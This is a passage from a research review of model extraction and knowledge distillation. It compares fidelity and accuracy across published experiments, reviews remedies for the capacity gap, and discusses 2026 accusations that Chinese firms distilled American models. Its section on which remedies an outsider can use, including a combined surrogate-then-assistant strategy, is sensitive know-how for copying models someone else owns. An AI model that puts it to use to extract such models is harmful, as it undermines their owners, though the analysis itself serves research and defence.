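The same-size experiments above don't measure how much fidelity a smaller copy would lose. The fairest comparison available is again between the two pretrained surrogates of Oliynyk and colleagues, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. The ResNet-18 surrogate's fidelity was 1.40 points lower for the pretrained target, but only 0.10 points lower for the ResNet-34 target without pretraining and 0.24 points lower for SimpleNet. On a test set of 10,000 images, the last two differences amount to 10 and 24 images, too few to establish an effect of size.

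Stanton and colleagues tested larger students and found that doubling the depth raised agreement with the teacher by two to three points at most. In one comparison, a student with 110 layers was more accurate than one with 56 but agreed with the teacher no more often.

Stanton and colleagues also enlarged the teacher while keeping the student the same size. On ImageNet, agreement rose from 85.5% with a single ResNet-50 teacher, which was the same size as the student, to 88.4% with an ensemble of five. They suggest that averaging several networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes, which makes the ensemble's outputs easier to learn. How hard a model is to copy therefore depends on more than its number of parameters.

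Xiao and colleagues found a larger effect when they made copies wider than their targets, which were small LeNet-5 networks. They repeated three existing attacks with five times as many units in each layer of the copy. DFME and MAZE generate artificial queries, while ActiveThief selects real images from other datasets.

| Dataset | Attack | Fidelity, target's width | Fidelity, five times as wide |
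|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DFME | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| MNIST | MAZE | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | ActiveThief | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | DFME | 58.6% | 92.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MAZE | 71.5% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ActiveThief | 78.1% | 84.5% |

The narrower copies had the target's architecture, so they could already represent its function. The improvement in the wider copies must therefore come from easier training or better generalisation. Xiao and colleagues explain that having more units makes it more likely that, for each of the target's units, some unit in the copy starts close to it and learns to match it. A copy narrower than its target might agree with it less for the same reason, but they did not test one.

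The largest gain in agreement came mostly with an improvement in accuracy. In the DFME attack on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 89.9% for the target, 87.8% for the wider copy and 57.7% for the narrower copy. The narrower copy disagreed with the target on 41% of images, and the accuracy gap alone made 32 of those 41 points unavoidable. The wider copy disagreed on about 7% of images, and its accuracy gap accounts for 2 of those points.

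The bound can also help check published figures. For a target that recognises house numbers with 94.30% accuracy, Xiao and colleagues list an ActiveThief copy with 69.31% accuracy and 90.23% fidelity. With those accuracies, fidelity could be at most 75.01% on the same test set, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

### Correct answers and errors

A copy matches its original much more often when the original is right. Oliynyk and colleagues found that surrogates with the same architecture as their targets matched 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their errors. The table below uses their published figures to extend this calculation to all nine pairs. Each cell gives the share of correct answers matched, then the share of errors matched.

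| Surrogate | Target: SimpleNet | Target: ResNet-34, no pretraining | Target: ResNet-34, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 94.8% / 43.6% | 94.4% / 48.0% | 91.7% / 43.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.9% / 22.7% | 97.7% / 29.9% | 97.0% / 43.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.5% / 19.4% | 98.4% / 21.1% | 98.2% / 51.4% |

The smallest surrogate always matched the fewest of the target's correct answers. But for the two weaker targets, it matched more than twice as many of the target's errors as the largest surrogate did. The ResNet-34 surrogates gave the right answer on about 70% of the images that these targets got wrong, which raised their accuracy but lowered their fidelity.

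SimpleNet shared more errors with the targets mostly because it misclassified more of the images they got wrong, which doesn't mean it was better at learning their mistakes. When a surrogate and its target were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer between 67% and 84% of the time, with no consistent advantage for SimpleNet. The targets had also trained on the query images, so their answers probably contained few mistakes to copy. Some images may look like a particular wrong class to most networks, so a surrogate could share errors with its target without ever seeing the target's answers. The experiment had no control surrogate to measure how often this happens.

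Size can also have the opposite effect on shared errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, described earlier, reports one setting in which a wider student matched more of its teacher's mistakes. Size alone therefore does not predict how many of the original's mistakes a copy will share.

### Does the target's accuracy limit fidelity?

Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its surrogates, because errors are harder to copy than correct answers. In their results, fidelity never exceeded the target's accuracy when the surrogate had the same architecture. But their SimpleNet target was 91.76% accurate, and its ResNet-34 surrogate reached a fidelity of 91.95%. Fidelity was higher than accuracy because the surrogate shared 160 of the target's errors and missed only 141 of its correct answers.

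The excess is only 19 images, but other experiments contradict the claim more clearly. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a LeNet-5 student agreed more than 99% of the time with a teacher that was about 85% accurate, and an ImageNet student agreed 85.5% of the time with a teacher that was 74.8% accurate. The target's accuracy is not an upper bound on fidelity, because an exact copy has a fidelity of 100% however inaccurate the original is.

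More accurate targets tend to be easier to copy faithfully. Zhang and colleagues studied 16 architectures and five datasets. In their main experiments, the surrogate had the target's architecture and learned from the target's own training images. They report a correlation of 0.94 between target accuracy and fidelity. For pairs of targets from different architecture families, accuracy predicted which one could be copied more faithfully in 89.8% of cases. Within a family, where accuracies were similar, it did so in only 53.7% of cases, hardly better than guessing. In one comparison of ResNets with 20, 32 and 44 layers, accuracy rose with depth from 90.9% to 92.4%, while fidelity fell from 81.4% to 80.3%.

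Zhang and colleagues explain these finer differences with the theory of the neural tangent kernel. In this theory, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights. The kernel $\Theta$ is a matrix that measures how strongly a weight update based on one training input would change the network's output on another. They use it to bound the disagreement between a surrogate and its target:

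$$1-F\le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{m_i\le\gamma\}+\frac{4K\,C}{\gamma N}\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\Theta}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2M_0/\delta)}{2N}},\qquad C=\Delta^{\top}\Theta^{-1}\Delta$$

$N$ is the number of training inputs and $K$ the number of classes. The margin $m_i$ is the surrogate's logit for the target's answer minus its highest other logit, so it is negative when the two models disagree. The first term is the share of training inputs whose margin is at most a chosen threshold $\gamma$. The second term grows with $C$, which measures the complexity of $\Delta$, the change that training made to the target's outputs. The third term accounts for the limited number of examples, and $M_0$ depends on $\gamma$, $N$, $K$ and the kernel. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

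(The second term probably needs the square root of $C$. As printed, scaling down all the outputs and the threshold together would shrink the penalty towards zero without changing a single prediction.)

As the theory suggests, targets with a higher $C$ were generally harder to copy than others in the same family. An estimate of $C$ based on a few hundred images correctly predicted which of two targets in the same family would be copied more faithfully in 88.9% of comparisons, but it was right only 55.4% of the time for targets from different families. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimate together with accuracy.

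The bound does not apply to a smaller copy, because its proof assumes that the surrogate has the target's architecture and starting weights. In the experiments, the surrogates changed size along with the targets, so the results do not show the effect of shrinking only the copy. The bound is also only an upper limit on disagreement, so a faithful copy may be possible even when the bound is high.

### Exaggerated confidence

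Two models can give the same top answer but differ in how confident they are. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the probabilities that teachers and students gave to the teacher's top answer on each input. Where the teacher had low confidence, the student often had even less, and in some settings the student was even more confident than the teacher where the teacher had high confidence.

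The student exaggerated the teacher's low confidence on the test data in all 18 image experiments, and on the training data in 13 of them. The pattern was less regular in language tasks, and it did not hold in four settings where the student and teacher had different architectures.

Nagarajan and colleagues found that students exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels whether they were smaller than their teachers or the same size, so a difference in capacity can't be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-100 test images, the effect was faint when a ResNet-56 taught a smaller ResNet-20, but strong when a MobileNet taught an identical MobileNet. Size did affect how well the students fitted the training data. The ResNet-56 teacher classified almost all its training images correctly, compared with 97.0% for its same-size student and 84.5% for the ResNet-20 student. A ResNet-20 trained directly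 on the labels reached 94.3%, so lack of capacity doesn't fully account for the smaller student's low score either.

They explain the exaggeration by the way gradient descent learns. In linear regression, the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and training learns the directions with more variation first. If $\lambda$ measures the variation in one direction, a teacher trained for time $t_T$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t_T}$ of its final weight in that direction. A student trained for time $t_S$ on the teacher's outputs is working towards the teacher's unfinished weight, so its own fraction is

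$$(1-e^{-\lambda t_S})(1-e^{-\lambda t_T})$$

Suppose the teacher and the student each train for three units of time on a strong direction with $\lambda=1$ and a weak one with $\lambda=0.1$. The teacher learns 95% of the strong direction and 26% of the weak one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. Stopping the teacher earlier would not produce the student's result, because the teacher had already learned 21% of the weak direction when it had learned 90% of the strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that when the student and teacher have learned the same share of the stronger direction, the student has always learned less of the weaker one. In experiments with small neural networks, they found the same bias in nearly all the directions they examined.

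This bias can make a student disagree with its teacher and still be more accurate. Nagarajan and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels. The teacher, a ResNet-56, had low confidence in many of those labels, and its students had even less. A student of the same size reached 72.7% accuracy on the test images, against 69.8% for the teacher. A smaller student, a ResNet-20, reached 69.2%, against 64.9% for the same network trained without a teacher. The students did better partly because they failed to copy some of what the teacher had learned from the wrong labels.

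The same bias can hurt the student if the teacher has not finished learning something useful. With ordinary CIFAR-100 labels, a ResNet-56 student improved when its identical teacher had fitted the whole training set, but got worse when the teacher had fitted only half. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that this is why distillation can fail on ImageNet even between two ResNet-18s, since the teacher classified only 78% of its training images correctly. Cho and Hariharan instead attributed the failure to the student's capacity. A larger teacher usually fits its training data better, which should help its students, so the teacher's poor fit alone does not explain why larger teachers can be worse.

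The study measured confidence and did not count how often the student's answers differed from the teacher's. Still, a student that is less confident than an already uncertain teacher is more likely to choose a different class. That would fit Jagielski and colleagues' finding that copies agree with the original most easily on typical images.

### Equally faithful copies can behave differently

Fidelity measures how often a copy agrees with the original, but not on which inputs. Two copies that each agree with the original on 96% of inputs may disagree with it on the same 4% or on two different sets. If the sets are different, the copies can disagree with each other on up to 8% of inputs.

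Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much this matters for extracted models. They used two attacks to copy target models for census data, medical images and financial text. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. These variants are a sample of the models an attacker might have obtained with similar fidelity.

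Two main measures describe how the variants differ. Discrepancy is the share of inputs on which the most divergent variant contradicts the original surrogate, and ambiguity is the share on which at least one variant contradicts it. For chest X-rays, fidelity stayed close to 96% and discrepancy below 4.4%, but ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%. In predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, discrepancy was 8% to 10% even when the variants had lost no more than 3% of their units.

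Each ambiguity figure covers thousands of variants, so a high figure is less alarming than it sounds. If 5,000 variants each changed a different random 0.1% of their answers, ambiguity would be about 99%, although any two variants would agree almost everywhere. Similarly, on a task of predicting whether people have moved house, ambiguity was between 40% and 100% while discrepancy was close to zero. Discrepancy is a better guide to what could go wrong with a single copy.

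Baltz and colleagues always gave the surrogates the target's architecture, so a smaller size cannot explain the differences. They expect surrogates with other architectures to vary more, but they did not test any.

The variants could also differ in how they treated groups of people. Baltz and colleagues compared predictions for White and Black people in the census data, including how often a model correctly identified positive cases in each group. For the income and employment tasks, the gap between groups varied noticeably between variants, even though their fidelity was similar. It varied much less for the task about moving house, where the surrogates agreed with the target almost perfectly.

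## What reduces the loss, and what access does each remedy need?

Several changes to training improve a small copy without enlarging it. In image classification, the largest gain came from very long training with new teacher outputs computed for every altered image, which cut one student's shortfall from 5.0 percentage points to 0.7. Adapting the teacher to the student, or training a slightly larger helper network alongside the student, usually added half a point to three points. Some remedies need only the teacher's outputs, but others require control of the teacher, which an outsider doesn't have.

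### Intermediate models

Mirzadeh and colleagues put a medium-sized network, the teacher assistant, between teacher and student. The assistant learns from the teacher, and the student then learns only from the assistant. They expected the student to find the assistant's outputs easier to match than the teacher's, partly because a smaller network makes less confident predictions.

| Student and teacher | Dataset | No teacher | Direct distillation | With an assistant |
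|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 10 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | 70.16% | 72.57% | 73.51% |
| 2 and 10 convolutional layers | CIFAR-100 | 41.09% | 44.57% | 44.92% |
| ResNet-8 and ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 88.52% | 88.65% | 88.98% |
| ResNet-8 and ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 61.37% | 61.41% | 61.82% |
| ResNet-14 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 65.20% | 66.60% | 67.36% |

The assistant helped in every row, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The best assistant was usually about halfway between teacher and student in accuracy, not in size. For the two-layer student on CIFAR-10, an assistant with four layers worked better than one with six or eight. On CIFAR-100, a chain through every available size did best. But each figure is the best test accuracy that an automatic search found in 120 trials. Yaşar's experience with choosing settings on the test set suggests this selection could account for some of the smaller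 gains.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on an upper limit on how much worse the student is than its teacher:

$$R(f_S)-R(f_T)\le O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_S|}{n^{\alpha}}\right)+\varepsilon$$

Here $|\mathcal F_S|$ measures the student's capacity, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\varepsilon$ is the approximation error. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between ½ and 1 and is smaller when the teacher is harder to learn from. Two easy steps can therefore have a smaller total estimation error than one hard step. The argument also assumes that the approximation errors of the two steps add up to no more than that of the single step. If $\varepsilon$ measures the distance between two functions, the triangle inequality means the two errors can't add up to less than the single-step error, so any benefit of the chain has to come from lower estimation error.

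Cho and Hariharan got no benefit from chains and did better with a middle network trained on labels alone. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a distilled middle network was the better teacher. A later comparison by Qian, Le and Harandi, in *A Good Teacher Adapts Their Knowledge for Distillation*, suggests that the student's size matters. Their teacher was a ResNet-110 four times the normal width, with 27 million parameters and 79.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The last column shows their method, explained below.

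| Student (parameters) | No teacher | Direct distillation | Chain of assistants | Adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 (0.08 million) | 62.28% | 61.47% | 62.25% | 63.44% |
| ResNet-14 (0.18 million) | 68.13% | 66.96% | 67.43% | 69.73% |
| WideResNet 40-1 (0.57 million) | 71.98% | 73.99% | 71.37% | 75.46% |
| WideResNet 16-2 (0.70 million) | 73.26% | 75.57% | 72.65% | 76.68% |
| MobileNetV2 (0.81 million) | 64.60% | 66.20% | 65.07% | 68.48% |
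| ShuffleNetV2 (1.35 million) | 71.82% | 76.36% | 74.91% | 77.96% |

The chain beat direct distillation only for the two smallest students, and even they did no better than they would have without a teacher. The other four scored 1.1 to 2.9 points lower with the chain than with direct distillation. Qian and colleagues describe a chain that runs down to a ResNet-14, which is smaller than these four students. If they used the whole chain every time, poorly chosen assistants could explain much of the drop. Still, the results give little reason to add an assistant unless the student is tiny.

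For language models, *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach in which the student learns from weaker teachers first and stronger ones later. It argues that the schedule should also account for how difficult each training example is, which earlier versions of the approach ignored.

### Adapting the teacher to the student

Qian and colleagues trace the capacity gap to the way a teacher's confidence varies between images of the same class. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's softened probability for some class on image $i$, and $q_i$ the student's. The soft-label loss depends on the average of $p_i\log q_i$, which splits into two parts:

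$$\frac1n\sum_i p_i\log q_i=\bar p\,\frac1n\sum_i\log q_i+\operatorname{cov}(p,\log q)$$

The first part uses only the teacher's average probability $\bar p$, so it conveys how similar the classes are. The covariance conveys which images the teacher finds easy or hard. (The printed formula averages over the whole training set, which would make $\bar p$ nearly the same for every class. The interpretation works if the average covers images of one true class at a time.)

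A large teacher may be confident that a picture shows a cat even if a dog's face is also visible, because it has learned features that settle the question. A small student without those features is misled when it is trained to be equally confident. To test this, Qian and colleagues trained ResNet-20 students on each part of the loss separately. The teacher's size made no difference when they used only the averages, but large teachers produced worse students when they used only the covariance. Li and colleagues gave a different explanation for image classifiers, based on the probabilities of wrong classes within a single image, although both mechanisms could operate together.

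To reduce the performance loss, Qian and colleagues first train a small student on true labels. They then freeze it and fine-tune the teacher for 10 to 30 passes through the data, using a training loss that rewards both correct answers and agreement with the small student. Finally, they distil the adapted teacher into a new student with random initial weights.

For ResNet-20, which reaches 69.06% alone, the results on CIFAR-100 were:

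| Teacher | Teacher's original accuracy | Standard distillation | Best of three other methods | Adapted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 72.34% | 70.66% | 72.19% | 72.50% |
| ResNet-110 | 74.31% | 70.67% | 72.01% | 72.68% |
| WideResNet 40-2 | 75.61% | 70.10% | 71.38% | 72.73% |
| ResNet-32, four times as wide | 79.42% | 69.83% | 70.52% | 72.63% |
| ResNet-56, four times as wide | 78.92% | 70.03% | 71.21% | 72.71% |
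| ResNet-110, four times as wide | 79.26% | 69.76% | 71.13% | 72.70% |

With the largest teacher, adaptation beat the best earlier method by about 1.6 points and standard distillation by 2.9. But an earlier method had reached 72.19% with the smallest teacher, so adaptation would add only about half a point for someone free to choose the teacher. Adaptation removed the penalty for using a large teacher without making the teacher's extra knowledge useful. The student of the largest adapted teacher was only 0.2 points better than the student of the smallest, and was 6.6 points below its teacher's original accuracy.

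A control experiment supports the explanation. When Qian and colleagues fine-tuned the wide ResNet-32 to agree with a larger network instead of a small one, its ResNet-20 student reached only 70.04%, so extra training of the teacher was not enough. With a ResNet-8 student, the whole adaptation procedure took 179 minutes, compared with 126 for standard distillation and 700 for a chain of assistants. Adaptation lowers the teacher's own accuracy, so an owner would want to keep the original as well. Cho and Hariharan stopped the teacher's training early for a similar purpose, but that may mean training the teacher again.

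### A helper that stays slightly ahead

A fixed teacher may be far ahead of the student at the start of training and too close to be useful later. In *Gap Preserving Distillation by Building Bidirectional Mappings with a Dynamic Teacher*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore add a second teacher that learns alongside the student. It begins as an enlarged version of the student with almost exactly the same outputs. To double a layer's width, for example, they duplicate its weights and halve the values so that the total stays the same. They also add parallel branches and initially multiply the branches' outputs by zero.

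The helper and the student share one set of weights. At each training step, the program extracts the student by keeping half the channels, rescaling them and merging the branches into a single layer. It then uses both networks' errors to update the shared weights. The student gets some of the benefit of training a larger network but keeps its small architecture.

When Guo and colleagues added the helper to an existing distillation method, ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.70% to 72.71% for a ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-34 teacher, and from 72.05% to 73.63% for a MobileNet student with a ResNet-50 teacher. In the ResNet-18 experiment, the helper alone added 0.66 points and sharing weights added another 0.35. A helper two or three times as wide as the student worked well, but one four times as wide added only 0.2 points.

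Replacing the ResNet-34 teacher with ViT-L, a much larger network with 85.14% accuracy, lowered the student's accuracy by 0.27 points under the existing method. With the helper, the student's accuracy did not fall, but it did not rise either, even though the new teacher was 12 points more accurate.

Guo and colleagues then removed the pretrained teacher and kept only the helper. ResNet-18 still improved from 70.07% to 71.87%, slightly more than the existing method had achieved with a ResNet-34 teacher. Much of the gain therefore comes from making a small network easier to train, which requires no access to anyone else's model.

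### Longer training on images

*Knowledge distillation* (Beyer, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) used standard distillation without true labels but trained the student, a ResNet-50, for far longer than usual. The teacher was a double-width ResNet-152 that was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection, and had 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

Beyer and colleagues found that long training worked only if teacher and student saw exactly the same version of each image. Training programs routinely crop images at random, and many people save time by computing the teacher's output once per image and reusing it. The stored output then describes a different crop from the one the student sees. The researchers instead ran the teacher on every new crop. Their best version also blended pairs of images. A blend has no clear true label, but the teacher still gives an output for the student to match.

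| Passes through ImageNet | True labels | Stored teacher outputs | Fresh outputs | Fresh outputs, blended images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 76.59% | 76.45% | 78.05% | 78.00% |
| 300 | 78.08% | 77.76% | 80.08% | 80.30% |
| 1,200 | 78.15% | 78.11% | 81.15% | 81.54% |
| 4,800 | 76.59% | 77.56% | 81.58% | 82.18% |
| 9,600 | – | 76.95% | 81.76% | 82.31% |

The student eventually overfitted and got worse when trained on labels or stored outputs, but with fresh outputs it was still improving after 9,600 passes. It finally reached 82.31% accuracy, closing about 86% of the gap between the best result from labels and the teacher. The student could represent a much better function than a normal training run had found, so most of the shortfall after 90 passes was not due to its size.

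Better teachers also produced better students here. A version of the teacher that was 83.7% accurate and used higher-resolution images raised the student's accuracy to 82.64%, and averaging the two teachers raised it to 82.82%. But these teachers were not obviously harder to learn from, so the result doesn't rule out a capacity gap with other teachers.

On three of four smaller datasets, the student finished slightly ahead of its teacher. On the fourth, which has only 1,020 training photographs of flowers, the student reached 77.5% after 1,000 passes and 96.9% after a million, compared with 97.8% for the teacher. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on the flower labels gave 97.5% after only 10,000 passes, so long distillation was not always the best use of computing time.

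### Why language models gave a different result

Busbridge and colleagues found that direct training eventually catches up with distillation. They acknowledge that this appears to contradict Beyer and colleagues, and they list differences between the experiments without deciding which one explains the conflict.

| | Beyer and colleagues | Busbridge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choosing among 37 to 1,000 image classes | Predicting the next token |
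| What longer training adds | More passes through the same images | Mostly new text |
| Direct training for a long time | Overfits | Keeps improving |
| Teacher's training data | Includes a larger image collection | Another part of the same text collection |
| Measure | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |

The second row is probably the most important. Beyer and colleagues had a fixed set of labelled images, and after a few hundred passes the student could learn little more from the labels. The teacher could supply a new target for every crop and blend of those images, which in effect gave the student more data. In the language experiments, ordinary text already supplied new examples with correct answers, so the teacher had no such advantage. The image teacher had also learned from pictures the student never saw, while the language teacher had learned from the same kind of data as its student.

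If this explanation is right, the two findings are compatible. Distillation can help for a very long time when labelled data is scarce, and its advantage should shrink as new data becomes available. Neither group tested this directly, which would mean giving an image student unlimited new labelled pictures or training a language student many times on the same small body of text.

### Training on the student's own text

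On-policy distillation lets a student language model practice recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher scores text that the student has written. If the student chose a token with probability 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.1, the training signal is $\log(0.1/0.4)\approx-1.4$, and the update makes that token less likely. This signal shows that the token was a poor choice but not which token would have been better. With the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the student can also learn which tokens the teacher prefers.

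Many versions also change the loss. Ordinary distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, which penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher considers likely. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the on-policy approach to a 2023 method, MiniLLM, that reverses the direction:

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q_a\log\frac{q_a}{p_a}$$

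where $q$ is the student and $p$ the teacher. This penalises the student for choosing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely.

The difference matters most when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, because it then affects which errors a student of a given capacity makes. For example, a teacher might give two good tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49 and a bad one 0.01, while a limited student can either give all three a probability of one third, or give the first 0.98 and the others 0.01 each. Minimising the ordinary divergence selects the even spread (0.36 against 1.57), although it produces the bad token a third of the time. Minimising the reversed divergence selects the concentrated option (0.62 against 0.91), which almost always produces a good token but rarely the second one.

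In one set of matched mathematics experiments that Song and Zheng review, the reversed divergence improved average accuracy by 2.45 points, but in one setting it also made answers much longer and less varied. Another study in their survey used artificial tasks to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the training text. Training the student on its own text made it better at problems with several steps, while the ordinary divergence was better for teaching new facts.

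Whether distillation saves computation depends on the alternative. Song and Zheng cite Qwen3, a family of language models in which 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation gave an 8-billion-parameter student a higher AIME 2024 score than 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning did. Those figures exclude the computation used to make the teacher. In a comparison of pretraining methods, the distillation method MiniLLM did worse than ordinary training at all three student sizes when running the teacher counted toward the same compute budget.

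On-policy training alone does not remove the capacity gap. The method in *SOD*, described earlier, reduces it by giving less weight to unreliable steps. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that two simpler changes can also help: capping extreme values of the training signal or compressing them on a logarithmic scale. Song and Zheng note that a compression rule that helps one pair of models can do worse than a simple cap when the mismatch is larger.

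Some very small students may get better guidance from copies of themselves than from larger models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gave a copy of the student a correct solution to read and used that copy's probabilities as guidance. For a 0.6-billion-parameter student, this guidance scored two to three times as high on the paper's measure of alignment as guidance from larger models. The paper suggests that the student could not use the larger models' reasoning because it was too different from its own. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored highest.

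A student's score may improve after on-policy distillation even if it learned little from the teacher. Song and Zheng describe an experiment that trained only on the 20% of the student's generated tokens to which it had assigned the lowest probabilities. Replacing the teacher's signal with a fixed penalty for those tokens worked about as well. At least in that case, most of the benefit came from discouraging the student's unlikely choices. The result covers only one form of the loss and does not show that teachers are unnecessary in general.

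The teacher's guidance can also be poor. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics, the longer the partial solution a teacher receives from the student, the less likely the teacher is to reach the right answer. Some methods therefore train the teacher to recover from the student's mistakes, which again requires control of the teacher's weights.

### What the remedies leave unchanged

None of these methods changes the set of functions a given small network can represent. The reversed divergence only changes which imperfect function the network learns, and even the helper used by Guo and colleagues is removed after training.

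Beyer and colleagues trained a MobileNet v3 student with the same teacher for 9,600 passes. It reached 76.97%, 6.0 points below the teacher, while the ResNet-50 was only 0.7 points below. The last 4,800 passes improved the MobileNet by just 0.13 points. Its remaining shortfall is consistent with a limit that longer training cannot remove, but does not prove one, since another training method might still find better weights.

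### Which remedies an outsider can use

The table lists the minimum access each remedy needs. Li and colleagues' logit correction needs only the teacher's probabilities, because the logarithms of these probabilities differ from the logits by the same amount for every class.

| Remedy | Access to the original | Can an outsider use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the teacher to the student | Control of its weights | No |
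| Stopping the teacher's training early | Control of its training | No |
| Correcting the teacher's logits | All its probabilities | If the service returns them |
| Teacher assistants, as tested | All its probabilities | If the service returns them |
| Helper network alongside a fixed teacher | Its probabilities | If the service returns them |
| Long training on fresh outputs | Its probabilities for every altered image | Rarely, because of the number of queries |
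| On-policy distillation with token scores | Its probabilities for the student's text | If the service scores text that users supply |
| On-policy training with written feedback | Only its answers | Yes |
| A larger or pretrained copy | Only its answers | Yes |
| More varied inputs | Only its answers | Yes |

An outsider cannot retrain the target to make it easier to copy. Long training is possible in principle, but 9,600 passes through ImageNet require about 12 billion teacher outputs, and Oliynyk and colleagues gave their attackers at most 45,000 queries. The outsider could store one answer per image and reuse it, but the results of Beyer and colleagues suggest that this removes most of the benefit of long training.

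On-policy training can work without the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng describe methods in which the teacher continues a partial answer from the student, or a separate model learns to judge the student's answers by comparing them with the teacher's. These methods still need to query the teacher, and a judgement of a whole answer carries less information than a score for every token.

An outsider's simplest option is to use a larger copy. A larger network can represent more functions, and pretraining can make up for having few queries, as the extraction experiments showed. Beyer and colleagues also found that pretraining helped in distillation when training was short. After 30 passes through the training data, their student reached 77.5% accuracy if it started from pretrained weights and 73.9% if it did not. After 4,800 passes, pretraining lowered accuracy slightly. An outsider with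 few queries is in the same situation as the student with short training.

More varied inputs also help if they resemble the task's own. When Beyer and colleagues distilled a pet-breed classifier using only photographs of food, the student classified about 30% of the pets correctly. With images that overlapped with the task's, it did almost as well as with real pet photographs, though it sometimes needed much longer training.

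An outsider who needs a small model could also combine these remedies by using the query budget to train a large pretrained surrogate, then using that surrogate as a teacher assistant for a smaller network. The surrogate would provide output probabilities for any number of inputs, and the outsider could adapt its weights to the student. The small copy would inherit any mistakes from the first step, but the second step would need no further access to the target.

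## Does the loss protect a model's owner?

The loss protects an owner only against some people who copy its model. It hinders someone who wants a small model to match a large one on many difficult tasks, but it does little to stop someone who needs one skill at a low price or who can afford a network about as large as the original.

The loss could protect a model's owner in two ways. A less accurate copy should be a weaker competitor, although it can still compete on price. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April that foreign companies cannot replicate the full capabilities of the American models they copy, but can sell similar models for less. A copy that often disagrees with the original should also be a poor stand-in for anyone who wants to study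 the original.

### A cheap substitute for one task

Suppose a company sends a million documents a month to a large model, which sorts 95% of them correctly and costs one cent per document. A small copy sorts 92% correctly and costs a tenth of a cent. The copy makes 30,000 more mistakes a month but saves $9,000, so it is the better choice if the extra mistakes cost less than 30 cents each on average. A mistake may cost less than that if the documents are newsletters, but probably costs more if they are medical records.

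Copiers who want only one skill can also concentrate their queries on it. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. A small loss in performance hardly weakens the incentive to copy, which a former Alibaba engineer described to Reuters as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

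Baltz and colleagues question whether a high-fidelity copy has the same economic value as its original, since equally faithful copies can behave differently. These differences matter to someone who wants to reproduce a rival's lending decisions, but much less to someone who just wants a good classifier.

### A rival general model

A company that wants to compete on many tasks may already own a very large network and can add the original's answers to its training data. A lack of capacity then causes little of the loss, but the company still faces the other limits described earlier, such as seeing only text and having too few examples.

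A student may even outperform its teacher. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic had full access to both models, so an outsider could not expect the same result.

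Lambert also points out a limit unrelated to model size. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which requires a model's own attempts at problems. Answers from another company's model cannot replace those attempts, so whoever copies the model still has to pay for most of the computation.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude,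 GPT, Gemini and Grok. It describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher's essay from June, similarly describes text from leading models as an efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

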